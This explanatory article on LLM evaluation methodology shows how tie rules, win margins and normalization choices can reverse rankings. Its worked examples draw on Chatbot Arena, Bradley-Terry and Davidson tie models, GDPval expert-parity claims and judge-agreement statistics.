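# How ties, margins and normalization choices change conclusions in pairwise model comparisons

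## What pairwise comparisons record and how they produce a ranking

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Researchers and companies use these comparisons to rank large language models on tasks that have no answer key. For example, most people can say which of two wedding speeches they prefer, even though neither can be marked right or wrong. An evaluator collects many such judgments, computes win rates or ratings from them, and ranks the models accordingly.

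To turn the judgments into a ranking, the evaluator decides how much a tie is worth, how large a difference must be before it counts, and what to correct for, such as the length of the answers or which one the judge read first. Different choices can put different models first, even with the same judgments.

### From a prompt to a verdict

The best-known source of pairwise comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe how it works in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can keep chatting with both until one seems better, and then votes for one or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote, and according to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know which models they are looking at do not count towards the ranking. Chiang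 and colleagues preferred pairwise votes to marks out of ten because it is hard to get a crowd of strangers to follow one grading scheme. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models.

Each vote becomes a row in a table with three columns: first model, second model and winner. *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that LMArena released in December 2025, before the company changed its name, needs only those columns to produce a basic leaderboard. The table omits the prompt and the answers, and it records a narrow preference the same way as a strong one.

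A model wins a comparison when the judge prefers its answer, loses when the judge prefers the other, and ties when the judge prefers neither. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports full vote counts from a site where researchers compare answers to questions about the scientific literature. Of 20,832 votes, 9,107 went to answer A, 9,392 went to answer B, 1,746 were ties and 587 were "both bad". A "both bad" vote is hard to use in a ranking because it gives information about quality but not about which model is better. Ties and "both bad" votes together made up 11% of the total, but the share can be much larger. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 30–40% of votes were ties in three datasets from Chatbot Arena.

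The judge can also be a language model. The evaluator gives it the prompt and both answers, asks which is better, and records the reply in the same three columns. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) ranks models from these verdicts, and the method in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) works the same way whether the judge is a human or a model.

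Different judges may give different verdicts on the same comparison. Zhao and colleagues took 2,000 human votes, left out the ties, and had a range of models pick the better answer. The best model, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the human vote 65.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. A second human expert gave the same verdict as the first in 82% of cases, and experts who redid their own comparisons after at least two weeks gave the same verdict in 94%. In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans prefer those responses.

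### Four summaries of the same counts

Suppose an evaluator compares model X with a fixed opponent, the reference model, on 100 prompts, then does the same with model Y. X wins 52 comparisons, ties 10 and loses 38. Y wins 30, ties 50 and loses 20. W, T and L denote the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and n is their total.

| Summary | Formula | The question behind it | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
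| Win rate | W / n | How often is it better? | 52% | 30% |
| Win-or-tie rate | (W + T) / n | How often is it no worse? | 62% | 80% |
| Decisive win rate | W / (W + L) | When the judge has a preference, how often is it for this model? | 57.8% | 60% |
| Half-credit score | (W + T/2) / n | How many points does it earn per comparison, if a tie earns half a point? | 57% | 55% |

X leads on the win rate and the half-credit score, and Y leads on the other two. Both rankings are calculated correctly. They differ because X often beats the reference model but also often loses to it, while Y mostly ties with it and seldom loses. Someone looking for a visible improvement on the reference model has reason to use the win rate, while someone who wants to replace it with a cheaper model without drawing complaints from users has reason to use the win-or-tie rate.

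The half-credit score and the decisive win rate rank X and Y differently because they compare wins with losses in different ways. The half-credit score equals 50% plus half the difference between wins and losses, as a share of all comparisons. X leads on this score because it has 14 more wins than losses (52 to 38), while Y has 10 more (30 to 20). The decisive win rate depends on the ratio of wins to losses, which is higher for Y.

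None of this could happen if X and Y tied equally often, because the one with more wins would also have fewer losses and would lead on every row. It could not happen in a direct match between X and Y either, because each model's wins are the other's losses and they have the same number of ties. The tie rule can still mislead a reader about who is ahead in a direct match. A model with 45 wins, 20 ties and 35 losses has beaten its opponent, but its 45% win rate looks like a defeat to anyone who expects the two models' win rates to add up to 100%.

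### Elo ratings and the Bradley-Terry model

Plain win rates are hard to compare when there are hundreds of models, because the models have not all faced the same opponents. Chiang and colleagues deliberately collected more votes on pairs of similar strength, where the outcome was least certain. A strong model therefore often faces other strong models, which lowers its raw win rate, whereas a rating takes the strength of its opponents into account.

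The Elo rating comes from chess. Before each comparison, the two current ratings give an expected score for model A:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the verdict, A's rating changes according to how far the result differed from the expectation:

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (actual score − expected score)

The actual score is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount as A's in the opposite direction, and K scales these changes. *MedArena* (2026), in which clinicians compare models' answers, starts every model at 1000 and uses K = 4. If A is then rated 1040 and B 1000, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.1)), or about 0.557. A gains 4 × (1 − 0.557) ≈ 1.8 points if it wins and drops 2.2 if it loses, because a loss is less expected than a win. A tie lowers A's rating by about 0.2 points because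 its expected score is slightly above 0.5.

Most arenas have since moved to the Bradley-Terry model, partly because Elo ratings depend on the order in which the votes arrive. It gives each model a strength, θ, and takes the chance that A beats B to be

1 / (1 + e^(−(θA − θB)))

This is the same curve as Elo's expected score, on another scale. Elo updates its ratings step by step, but here a computer takes all the votes at once and finds the strengths that make them most probable. With only two models and no ties, the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. A model that wins 60 of 100 votes has odds of 1.5 to 1 and a lead in strength of 0.405.

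Leaderboards usually multiply these strengths by 400/ln 10, about 173.7, and add a constant so that the numbers look like chess ratings. The lead of 0.405 becomes 70 points. Many sites still call the result an Elo score. The constant is a convention and doesn't change the order of the models or any prediction about them. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* uses 1500, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, sets the average rating to 1000.

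On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Gaps at the top of a leaderboard are much smaller. On 22 November 2026, Arena ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. With a seven-point gap, the leader would beat the runner-up with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)), or about 51 times in 100.

What "come out ahead" means depends on how ties are handled. The basic Bradley-Terry model does not account for ties (some extensions add a parameter for them), so evaluators deal with them in different ways. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* adds half a win to each side. Zhao and colleagues get the same result by duplicating every vote and giving each side half of the tied copies. *What Wins a Vote?* keeps only the decisive votes. When ties count as half-wins, the 0.51 is a predicted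 score that includes this half credit, whereas if ties were dropped, it would be the predicted win rate among decisive votes.

*fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting models, proves that average win rates and Bradley-Terry ratings rank models in the same order when every model is compared with every other on the same tasks. Roughly, the best fit reproduces each model's average win rate, and when models face the same opponents, a higher average requires a higher strength. This guarantee does not extend to arenas where some pairs of models are compared more often than others.

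### Conventions and sampling noise

A ranking can change for two quite different reasons, and it is easy to take one for the other.

One source of uncertainty in a ranking is sampling noise, since a different set of visitors would have produced slightly different counts. Noise shrinks as votes accumulate. In Arena's November 2026 table, a model with 819 votes has a rating interval of ±21 points, and a model with 153,897 votes has one of ±2. Since November 2025, Arena has also printed a rank spread, which is the best and worst rank a model could have given everyone's intervals. The first-place model in the November 2026 table has a rating of 1526 ± 10, so its rating might be as low as 1516. Two other models have intervals that reach above 1516, so the leader's rank spread is 1 to 3.

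The other reason is a convention, which is a rule for processing the votes after they are collected. A reversal occurs when changing only the convention, with the same data, changes which of two models comes out ahead. Collecting more votes does not remove a reversal, because each convention defines its own quantity and more votes only make the estimate of each quantity more precise. With 100 comparisons each, X's lead of 2 points on the half-credit score has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 6 points, and Y's lead of 2.2 points on the decisive win rate has one of almost 9, so either lead could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 comparisons each in the same proportions, the standard errors fall to about 0.6 and 0.9 points. Both leads are then probably real, but X still leads on one measure and Y on the other.

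*MedArena* and Zhao and colleagues both compute intervals by bootstrapping. They draw votes at random from the collected ones, recalculate the ratings, and repeat this many times to see how much the ratings move. Every repetition uses the same tie rule, so the resulting error bars don't show whether another rule would reverse the ranking.

Arena publishes its leaderboard both with and without ties. Dropping ties removes roughly a quarter of the leading models' votes and widens the gap between the first and hundredth models from 87 points to 113, which raises the leader's predicted score against the hundredth from 62% to 66%. Both figures are correct, but the first counts a tie as half a win and the second is the win rate among decisive votes. The first eight places stay the same, but just below them a Google model leads an Anthropic model by 1497 to 1496 with ties and trails it by 1514 to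 1515 without them. This meets the definition of a reversal, but the ratings have intervals of 3 to 6 points on either side, so a one-point gap was never evidence that one model was better. A reversal is worth worrying about when the gap is larger than the noise under both conventions.

A new judge or a new set of prompts belongs to neither category, because it changes the data. Chiang and colleagues had graduate students re-judge 160 comparisons of GPT-4-Turbo with Llama-2-13B and 160 with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Based on the original visitors' votes, GPT-4-Turbo's win rate was 81.2% against Llama and 76.3% against GPT-3.5. Based on the votes of one of the students, the order was reversed, with 86.9% against Llama and 89.4% against GPT-3.5. The reversal could reflect a real difference in taste or care, or it could be chance, since gaps of this kind have a standard error of around 4 points at that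 sample size.

### The decisions an evaluator meets

In a typical evaluation the choices come up in about this order:

1. Which verdicts may the judge give, and what is a tie worth?
2. How much better must an answer or a model be before the difference counts as a win? This is the margin.
3. What happens when a judge favours an answer because of where it appears on the screen or in the prompt? This tendency is position bias.
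4. Should longer or more elaborately formatted answers keep the advantage that their appearance gives them?
5. How often would the outcome have occurred anyway, and should the evaluator subtract that base rate?
6. Which procedure turns all the comparisons into one ranking?

The third, fourth and fifth are all forms of normalization, which makes scores comparable by dividing by something, subtracting it or controlling for it statistically.

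Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* entry for 12 May 2026 describes an experiment that turned 10% of the site's ordinary one-model chats into comparisons of two models. Visitors could choose a side or skip, and Arena discards the skips, so these votes contain no ties. The votes also favoured the model on the left and models from the same organization as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley-Terry fit. The votes now count towards the same leaderboards as those of visitors who could choose "tie".

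## Counting ties

Suppose an evaluator compares two models, A and B, with the same reference model on 100 prompts each. A wins 62 comparisons, loses 38 and never ties. B wins 30, loses 10 and ties 60.

| Tie rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 62% | 30% | A |
| Half-credit score | 62% | 60% | A |
| Decisive win rate | 62% | 75% | B |
| Win-or-tie rate | 62% | 90% | B |

A scores 62% in every row because it has no ties, so the disagreement comes entirely from the value that each rule places on B's 60 ties. A tie earns nothing under the win rate, half a point under the half-credit score and a full point under the win-or-tie rate. Dropping ties seems to avoid putting any value on them, but it has the same effect as splitting them in the same proportion as the decisive votes. B won three quarters of its decisive comparisons. If each of its ties earns three quarters of a point,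 B gets 30 + 0.75 × 60 = 75 points out of 100, which is exactly its decisive win rate. The same is true for any counts:

W / (W + L) = (W + cT) / n, where c = W / (W + L)

Dropping ties therefore gives a model more credit for each tie when it wins a larger share of its other comparisons. A and B score the same if a tie counts as 32/60 of a point, or about 0.53. A is just ahead if a tie counts as half a point, and B is well ahead if it counts as three quarters.

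A's two-point lead on the half-credit score is smaller than its standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be chance. But the gaps in win rate (32 points) and win-or-tie rate (28 points) are each more than four times their standard errors, so 100 comparisons per model are enough to show that A both beats and loses to the reference model more often than B does.

### Direct and indirect comparisons

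When two models are compared directly, counting each tie as half a win always gives the same winner as dropping ties, because under both rules a model scores above 50% exactly when it has more wins than losses.

The two rules differ on the size of the lead. Dropping ties divides the lead's distance from 50% by the share of votes that are not ties. If 30–40% of votes are ties, as in the arena datasets that Tang and colleagues studied, the lead looks 1.4 to 1.7 times as large. Arena's two leaderboards fit this pattern. A quarter of the votes were ties, and leaving them out raised the leader's predicted score against the hundredth-ranked model from 12 points above 50% to 16.

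So these two rules can rank A and B differently only through a third model. In the opening example, A and B were never compared directly, and the reference model is their only link. On the usual leaderboard scale, half credit places A 85 points above the reference model and B 70 points above it. Dropping ties leaves A at 85 but moves B to 191, so B goes from 15 points behind A to 106 points ahead.

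Direct comparisons between A and B might not prevent this. If they also met 100 times and won 50 each, a Bradley-Terry fit would still rank A first with half credit for ties and B first with ties dropped, because only their results against the reference model would separate them. On an arena with hundreds of models, most of the evidence about any two comes from their results against other models.

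### Statistical models with a tie parameter

An evaluator can also use a statistical model to estimate how ties arise, instead of fixing their value in advance. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) applies two older models of this kind to Chatbot Arena. Both extend the Bradley-Terry model, in which A beats B with probability πA / (πA + πB), where π = e^θ.

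Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that a judge cannot tell two answers apart when the difference between them is below a threshold, η. With ν = e^η, which is at least 1, the probabilities are:

P(A wins) = πA / (πA + νπB)

P(B wins) = πB / (νπA + πB)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1) πA πB / ((πA + νπB)(νπA + πB))

Davidson's model, from 1970, gives ties a term of their own, which depends on the geometric mean of the two strengths:

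P(A wins) = πA / D

P(B wins) = πB / D

P(tie) = ν√(πAπB) / D, where D = πA + πB + ν√(πAπB)

Here ν can be any positive number, and a larger ν means more ties.

Two equally strong models tie a third of the time if ν is 2 in Rao and Kupper's model or 1 in Davidson's. If one model's π is four times the other's, a lead of about 240 leaderboard points, Rao and Kupper's model predicts 67% wins, 22% ties and 11% losses for the stronger model, and Davidson's predicts 57%, 29% and 14%. In both models, ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows.

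These models look more neutral than a fixed credit for ties, but they can reproduce the same conventions. If every pair of models has the same number of comparisons and all pairs share one ν, Davidson's model ranks models in exactly the same order as the half-credit score. The reason lies in how the votes enter the fit:

1. The computer looks for the strengths that make the logarithm of the votes' probability as large as possible. A win for A adds θA to this total, and a tie between A and B adds (θA + θB)/2, because √(πAπB) = e^((θA + θB)/2). A's results therefore enter the fit only through its wins plus half its ties.
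2. At the best fit, each model's predicted half-credit total equals its actual one.
3. The predicted half-credit score against any given opponent rises with a model's strength. When two models have faced the same opponents equally often, the one with the higher total must therefore have the higher strength.

The same argument applies to A and B, since each was compared only with the reference model. The best fit places A about 124 points above the reference model and B about 102. It also predicts that each will tie in about 30% of its comparisons, but A never tied and B tied in 60%.

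Giving each pair its own ν removes that error, but it also puts B 106 points ahead again. In Davidson's model, the odds of a win against a loss are πA/πB, regardless of how common ties are. Once ν is free to match each pair's tie rate, ties no longer affect the fitted strengths, which are the same as those from a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the decisive votes alone.

Ameli and colleagues take a middle course, giving each model a small set of tie parameters and adding the contributions of the two models in a pair. On Chatbot Arena data, the versions with a single tie parameter, ν, had errors of more than 10% on ties, and the new version cut those errors by two orders of magnitude. This is good evidence that tie rates vary between pairs in ways that one parameter cannot capture. It does not settle whether a model that ties often deserves credit for doing so.

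In Rao and Kupper's model, the probability of a tie is a constant times the chance that A wins times the chance that B wins. A tie therefore affects the fit like one full win plus one full loss for each side, which differs from both simple rules and can change the ranking. For example, a model with 27 wins, 71 ties and 2 losses against the reference model has a half-credit score of 62.5%, just above A's 62%, but Rao and Kupper's model with one shared ν ranks A higher.

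### Ties caused by the prompt

Half credit and both single-parameter models treat a tie as a sign that two models are close in strength. Under the Elo rule with K = 4, a model rated 200 points above its opponent has an expected score of 0.76, so it loses about one point when they tie. That loss is reasonable if the weaker model did unusually well, but it makes little sense if the visitor asked for the capital of France and both models answered correctly.

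Tang and colleagues tested whether updating ratings after ties is useful. They used 106,000 votes on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 models with web search and 30,000 on 17 models that can read images. They went through each dataset in the order the votes arrived, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They predicted a tie when the two models' expected scores were close enough. They then repeated this without updating the ratings after ties, but still included ties among the results to predict.

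They did this with four rating systems. Besides Elo and a version of the Bradley-Terry model that updates after each vote, they used Glicko-2, a chess system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, and TrueSkill, which Microsoft built to match players on Xbox Live. As a control, they skipped the same number of updates at random.

| Rating system | Relative change in accuracy when skipping ties | When skipping random updates |
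|---|---|---|
| Elo | +3.0% | −0.1% |
| Bradley-Terry | +1.1% | −0.1% |
| Glicko-2 | +0.7% | −0.1% |
| TrueSkill | +0.5% | 0.0% |

The control rules out that ratings improve simply because there are fewer updates. Tang and colleagues also set the cutoff for predicting a tie at the value that worked best with tie updates included, which should have favoured keeping those updates. Skipping ties also improved predictions of ties. But the gains are small. On the image dataset, Elo's accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1% and Bradley-Terry's from 47.0% to 47.5%.

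To find out where ties come from, they had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for difficulty, and 1.35 times as likely on prompts rated 0 for subjectivity, which usually have one right answer. On the most subjective prompts, people were more likely to pick a winner. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on ties. They were noticeably rarer only in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, at 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. That fits poorly with the single-parameter models, in which ties should become steadily rarer as the gap grows.

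Tang and colleagues tested prediction. They do not show that skipping ties would have put a different model first, and their explanation gives some reason to expect that it often would not. If ties depended only on the prompt, models that received the same mix of prompts would tie equally often, and all four rules would rank them in the same order against a common set of opponents. Half credit would only move the ratings closer together. The tie rule matters more when some models tie far more often than others.

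### GDPval and the claim of parity with experts

That condition holds in GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that AI companies have used to claim that models match human professionals. A model produces a piece of office work, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a nursing care plan. A professional from the same occupation compares it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which. The graders rate the model's work as better than, as good as or worse than the expert's, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025).

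The human expert therefore serves as the reference model. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three graders assess each sample, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, and graders rated 47.6% of its work as better than or as good as the expert's.

The 47.6% figure counts both wins and ties, so the experts won the other 52.4% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.1 therefore lost more often than it won and had not reached parity, whatever share of the 47.6% was ties.

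Three months later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) described GPT-5.2 Thinking as the company's first model to perform at or above the level of a human expert, because it beat or tied professionals in 70.9% of comparisons. An appendix also gives the share of clear wins, so readers can calculate the shares of ties and losses by subtraction.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
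| Wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| Ties | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% |
| Losses | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% |
| Win-or-tie rate | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Half-credit score | 37.2% | 60.4% | 67.1% |
| Decisive win rate | 36.7% | 63.1% | 69.8% |
| OpenAI's "no ties" score | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

The three models rank in the same order under every rule, though the gaps between them change. GPT-5.2 Pro leads GPT-5.2 Thinking by only 3.2 points on OpenAI's headline figure, but by 10.2 points on wins. Someone deciding whether Pro is worth its higher price could reasonably reach different conclusions from those two numbers.

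GPT-5.2 Thinking won slightly less than half of its comparisons, which is consistent with the claim of parity because the experts won only 29.1%. On this benchmark, the model did better than the experts under any rule that treats both sides alike.

OpenAI does not define the "no ties" score. The decisive win rate would be about two points higher for both newer models, so the score is clearly something else. Graders may have had to pick a side. If so, they gave GPT-5.2 Thinking 11.2 of its 21.1 percentage points of ties, or 53%, and GPT-5.2 Pro 54%. Half credit would then approximate well how professionals choose when they cannot declare a tie. Dropping ties would overstate the models' performance, because it is equivalent to assuming that Thinking would have won 63% of its tied comparisons and Pro 70%.

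For models in the middle of the range, the comparison with experts depends more on how ties are counted. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 poster describes several newer models as above a "50% parity line" and reports that the best one wins or ties about 74% of the time. If the line applies to wins plus ties, it is too low to mark parity. Two equally good competitors each have a win-or-tie rate of 50% plus half the tie share, or about 61% when 21% of comparisons are ties. A model with 35% wins, 21% ties and 44% losses would score 56% and clear the line, even though it loses more often than it wins.

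Later announcements contain less information. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) compared six models on wins or ties:

| Model | Win-or-tie rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

All six models are probably ahead of the experts. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 32.7% of its comparisons, would be behind only if more than 34.6% were ties, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's tie share was 21.1%. The order among the top five is much less certain. They are within 4.6 points of each other, while the tie shares of GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Pro differed by 7 points. If GPT-5.5's tie share were higher than Claude Opus 4.7's by that much, Claude would rank first on wins. We can't tell from win-or-tie rates alone whether anything like this happened.

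Published results for newer models do not resolve the question. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, a separate evaluation built on GDPval tasks, gives Elo ratings, but readers cannot work out from them how often a model won or tied.

### When a win-or-tie rate becomes a win rate

People often repeat GDPval scores without saying whether they include ties. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, wrote that GPT-5.2 "wins 71% of the time" against human experts, but it won 49.8% of the time and tied another 21.1%. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, the first table labels the model's 83.0% as "wins or ties", while a longer table further down labels the same number only "GDPval". Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes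 scores from the public GDPval leaderboard, shows the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as a menu option, so its default chart isn't directly comparable with the scores in OpenAI's announcements.

The label is unclear in the original paper too. Patwardhan and colleagues use a "win rate", w, to estimate how much time a professional saves by trying a model once, reviewing the result and redoing the work if it is not good enough:

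expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × expert's own time

The paper defines w as how often graders rate the model's work as better than the expert's. But w probably includes ties, because the paper uses 39.0% for GPT-5, which is closer to the 38.8% that OpenAI later listed as wins or ties than to the 35.5% it listed as wins. Including ties suits this calculation, since a professional has no reason to redo work that is as good as their own.

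Counting ties makes little difference for GPT-5. An expert takes 404 minutes on average and a review takes 109, and the paper finds that the work goes 1.12 times as fast with the model. If only wins counted, the figure would be about 1.08. The choice matters far more for GPT-5.2 Thinking because it ties much more often. If a review still took 109 minutes and the model's running time were negligible, the model would save 23% of the expert's time when only wins count and 44% when ties count too.

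### Agreement between judges

The tie rule also affects how reliable a judge appears. In 2023, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. When they included ties, and counted verdicts that changed with the display order as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 66% of first-turn comparisons, while people agreed with each other on 63%. When they kept only the votes in which both judges had picked a side, the figures rose to 85% and 81%. Part of the increase comes from having fewer possible verdicts, since random guessing succeeds a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. The well-known finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time therefore depends on leaving out ties. The finding that GPT-4 does about as well as a second human depends less on the tie rule, because it held both with and without ties.

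Patwardhan and colleagues use a measure between these two for GDPval. They score each verdict as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and calculate agreement as the average of

1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

Two graders score 0 if they pick opposite sides and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie. By this measure, agreement was 70.8% between human graders and 65.7% between an automated grader and humans.

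These numbers look less respectable when compared with what an uninformative grader would score. A grader that declared every comparison a tie would get half a point whenever the human had a preference and a full point whenever the human also saw a tie. If humans declared ties in 20% of comparisons, that grader would reach 60% agreement without looking at the work. This baseline would be lower for GPT-5, which has 3.3% ties, and higher for a model that ties often. Agreement figures for different models are therefore hard to compare without their tie rates, and none of them should be compared with an 85% figure that excludes ties.

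### "Both good" and "both bad"

All four rules treat every tie alike, whether the judge thought both answers were excellent or both were useless. In Zhao and colleagues' votes on scientific answers, a quarter of the votes without a preference were "both bad". Suppose two models each win 30 comparisons, tie 60 and lose 10 against the same reference model. If one model's ties are all "both good" and the other's are all "both bad", they score the same under every rule, but only the first is likely to be of much use. Two refusals can also be judged a tie, and what that tie means depends on whether refusing was right.

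A win-or-tie rate that counts "both bad" votes as ties still works for someone deciding whether to replace the reference model with a cheaper one, because both models answer those prompts badly. But deciding whether to use a model at all requires knowing how many of its answers were good enough, which the rate doesn't measure. An arena can easily keep the two kinds of tie separate by storing which button the visitor pressed.

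Losses have the same limitation. Patwardhan and colleagues showed other professionals a sample of the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human expert. These graders most often rated GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the new grader thought the model's version was better. A win-or-tie rate can therefore understate as well as overstate how often a model's work is usable.

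Anyone who cites a win rate as evidence of visible improvement should also report the loss rate, because a 45% win rate is good if the model loses 20% of the time and poor if it loses 55%. Counting a tie as half a win suits someone who has to choose one model for everything and would be equally happy with either answer when the judge declares a tie.

Dropping ties is most defensible when they come from prompts too easy to separate any models, as Tang and colleagues suspect many arena ties do. It becomes risky when one model ties far more often than the others. A model with 2 wins, 97 ties and 1 loss against the reference model has a decisive win rate of 67%, higher than A's 62%, but that rate is based on only three votes. Its half-credit score of 50.5% reflects much better how close it is to the reference model.

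## Setting the margin for a win

Half credit for ties and dropping ties always give the same winner in a direct match. The margin, or the smallest difference that counts as a win, can change the winner even there. Evaluators set one in three places:

- between two answers that the judge has scored separately, where the evaluator decides how large a gap in scores makes a win
- between a slight preference and a strong one, where the evaluator decides how much more the strong one counts
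- between two models on a leaderboard, where the publisher decides how large a gap in ratings earns a separate rank

### Slight wins and strong wins

Suppose a judge scores two models' answers to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Model A has a slight win of one point on 60 prompts, and model B has a strong win of three points on the other 40.

| Rule | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every win counts once | 60 | 40 | A |
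| Strong wins count three times | 60 | 120 | B |
| Slight wins become ties, worth half a point to each side | 30 | 70 | B |

A leads as long as a strong win counts for less than 1.5 slight wins, since 60/40 = 1.5. B also leads on the plain average of the scores, by 0.6 points. A's lead under equal counting is about two standard errors and B's lead with triple weights is about three, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either.

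The right rule depends on what the gaps mean to the user. If a one-point gap means a smoother paragraph and a three-point gap means a wrong calculation, B is probably the better assistant. If the models write advertising copy and a client picks the version they like more, A wins 60% of the time and the size of each win doesn't matter.

### Turning scores into wins

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 1,024 tasks from real conversations with chatbots, and a language model scores each answer from 1 to 10. To save money, WildBench computes Elo ratings by converting these scores into pairwise comparisons. Its section *WB-Elo Computation* estimates that scoring 50 models costs $250, while having a judge compare every pair would cost $18,000. A gap of at least three points counts as a win, and anything smaller is a tie.

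This margin keeps small random score differences from counting as wins, but three points is a lot on this scale. For example, a 6 and an 8 tie, even though the scoring guide describes a 6 as a fair answer with problems such as factual errors and an 8 as a good answer that could be improved.

Coarse scores can create an unintended margin. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied best-of-N selection, where a judge picks the best of several answers to the same prompt. The judge, GPT-5, could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. As a result, 67% of pairs of answers tied, compared with only 16% under the reference labels used as the standard of quality.

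Rounding also distorts score differences. If a judge uses only multiples of five, answers that deserve 83 and 87 both get 85, so a four-point difference disappears. Answers that deserve 87 and 88 get 85 and 90, so a one-point difference becomes five.

Landesberg then had the same judge compare 7,000 pairs directly, and the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores had tied although one answer had a better reference label. When comparing directly, the judge picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, with 78.5% accuracy. Accuracy rose from 66.3% for pairs with close labels to 94.1% for pairs with labels far apart, so some tied scores had hidden large differences that the judge could easily recognize. Equal scores from a coarse judge are therefore poor evidence that two answers are equally good.

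Direct comparison is not always better, though. When Landesberg tested choosing the best of four answers and strictly accounted for the compute used, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately, with both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The quality of the judge also matters. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, choosing by GPT-5.2's separate scores achieved 69% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones, compared with 19% for Llama 3.3 70B.

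If the judge expresses its preference as a number between 0 and 1, an evaluator can avoid a cutoff by counting that number as a fraction of a win. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares three ways of turning such numbers into wins for a Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose the judge prefers A at 0.52 on 60 prompts and B at 0.90 on 40. A wins 60 to 40 if every preference above 0.5 counts as a full win, but B wins 64.8 to 35.2 if the preferences count as fractions.

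| Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Anything above 0.5 is a win | 60 | 40 |
| Anything from 0.475 to 0.525 is a tie | 30 | 70 |
| Add up the preferences themselves | 35.2 | 64.8 |

The paper reports that the last method produces more accurate rankings. It makes sense to count a preference of 0.52 for less than one of 0.90. But these numbers may measure how sure the judge is rather than how much better the answer is. For example, a judge can be almost certain which of two nearly identical essays is better if only one has a spelling mistake.

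### Weights in WildBench and Arena-Hard

WildBench also has a judge compare each model's answers with those of three reference models. A model gets 1 point if its answer is much better, 0.5 if it is slightly better and 0 for a tie, and it loses the same amounts when its answer is worse. A strong win is worth two slight ones, which is already enough to put B ahead of A in the example.

An optional rule discounts a slight win further, to a tie, if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. Strong wins keep their full value. The rule is meant to reduce the effect of judges' preference for long answers.

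Lin and colleagues compared WildBench's ranking of 14 models with Chatbot Arena's, both without this rule and with K set to 500. Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings put in the same order, was 0.912 both times, so each version disagreed with the Arena on four of the 91 pairs. Spearman's correlation, which also depends on how far apart the two rankings place each model, fell from 0.978 to 0.974. The rule must therefore have changed the order of at least two pairs of models.

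So the rule changed the order slightly but did not bring it closer to the Arena's. The team tried five values of K and chose 500 because the resulting scores correlated best with human judgments. Even so, the Pearson correlation, which uses scores instead of ranks, rose only from 0.973 to 0.976. That is weak evidence for the rule, especially since the team picked the best of five settings.

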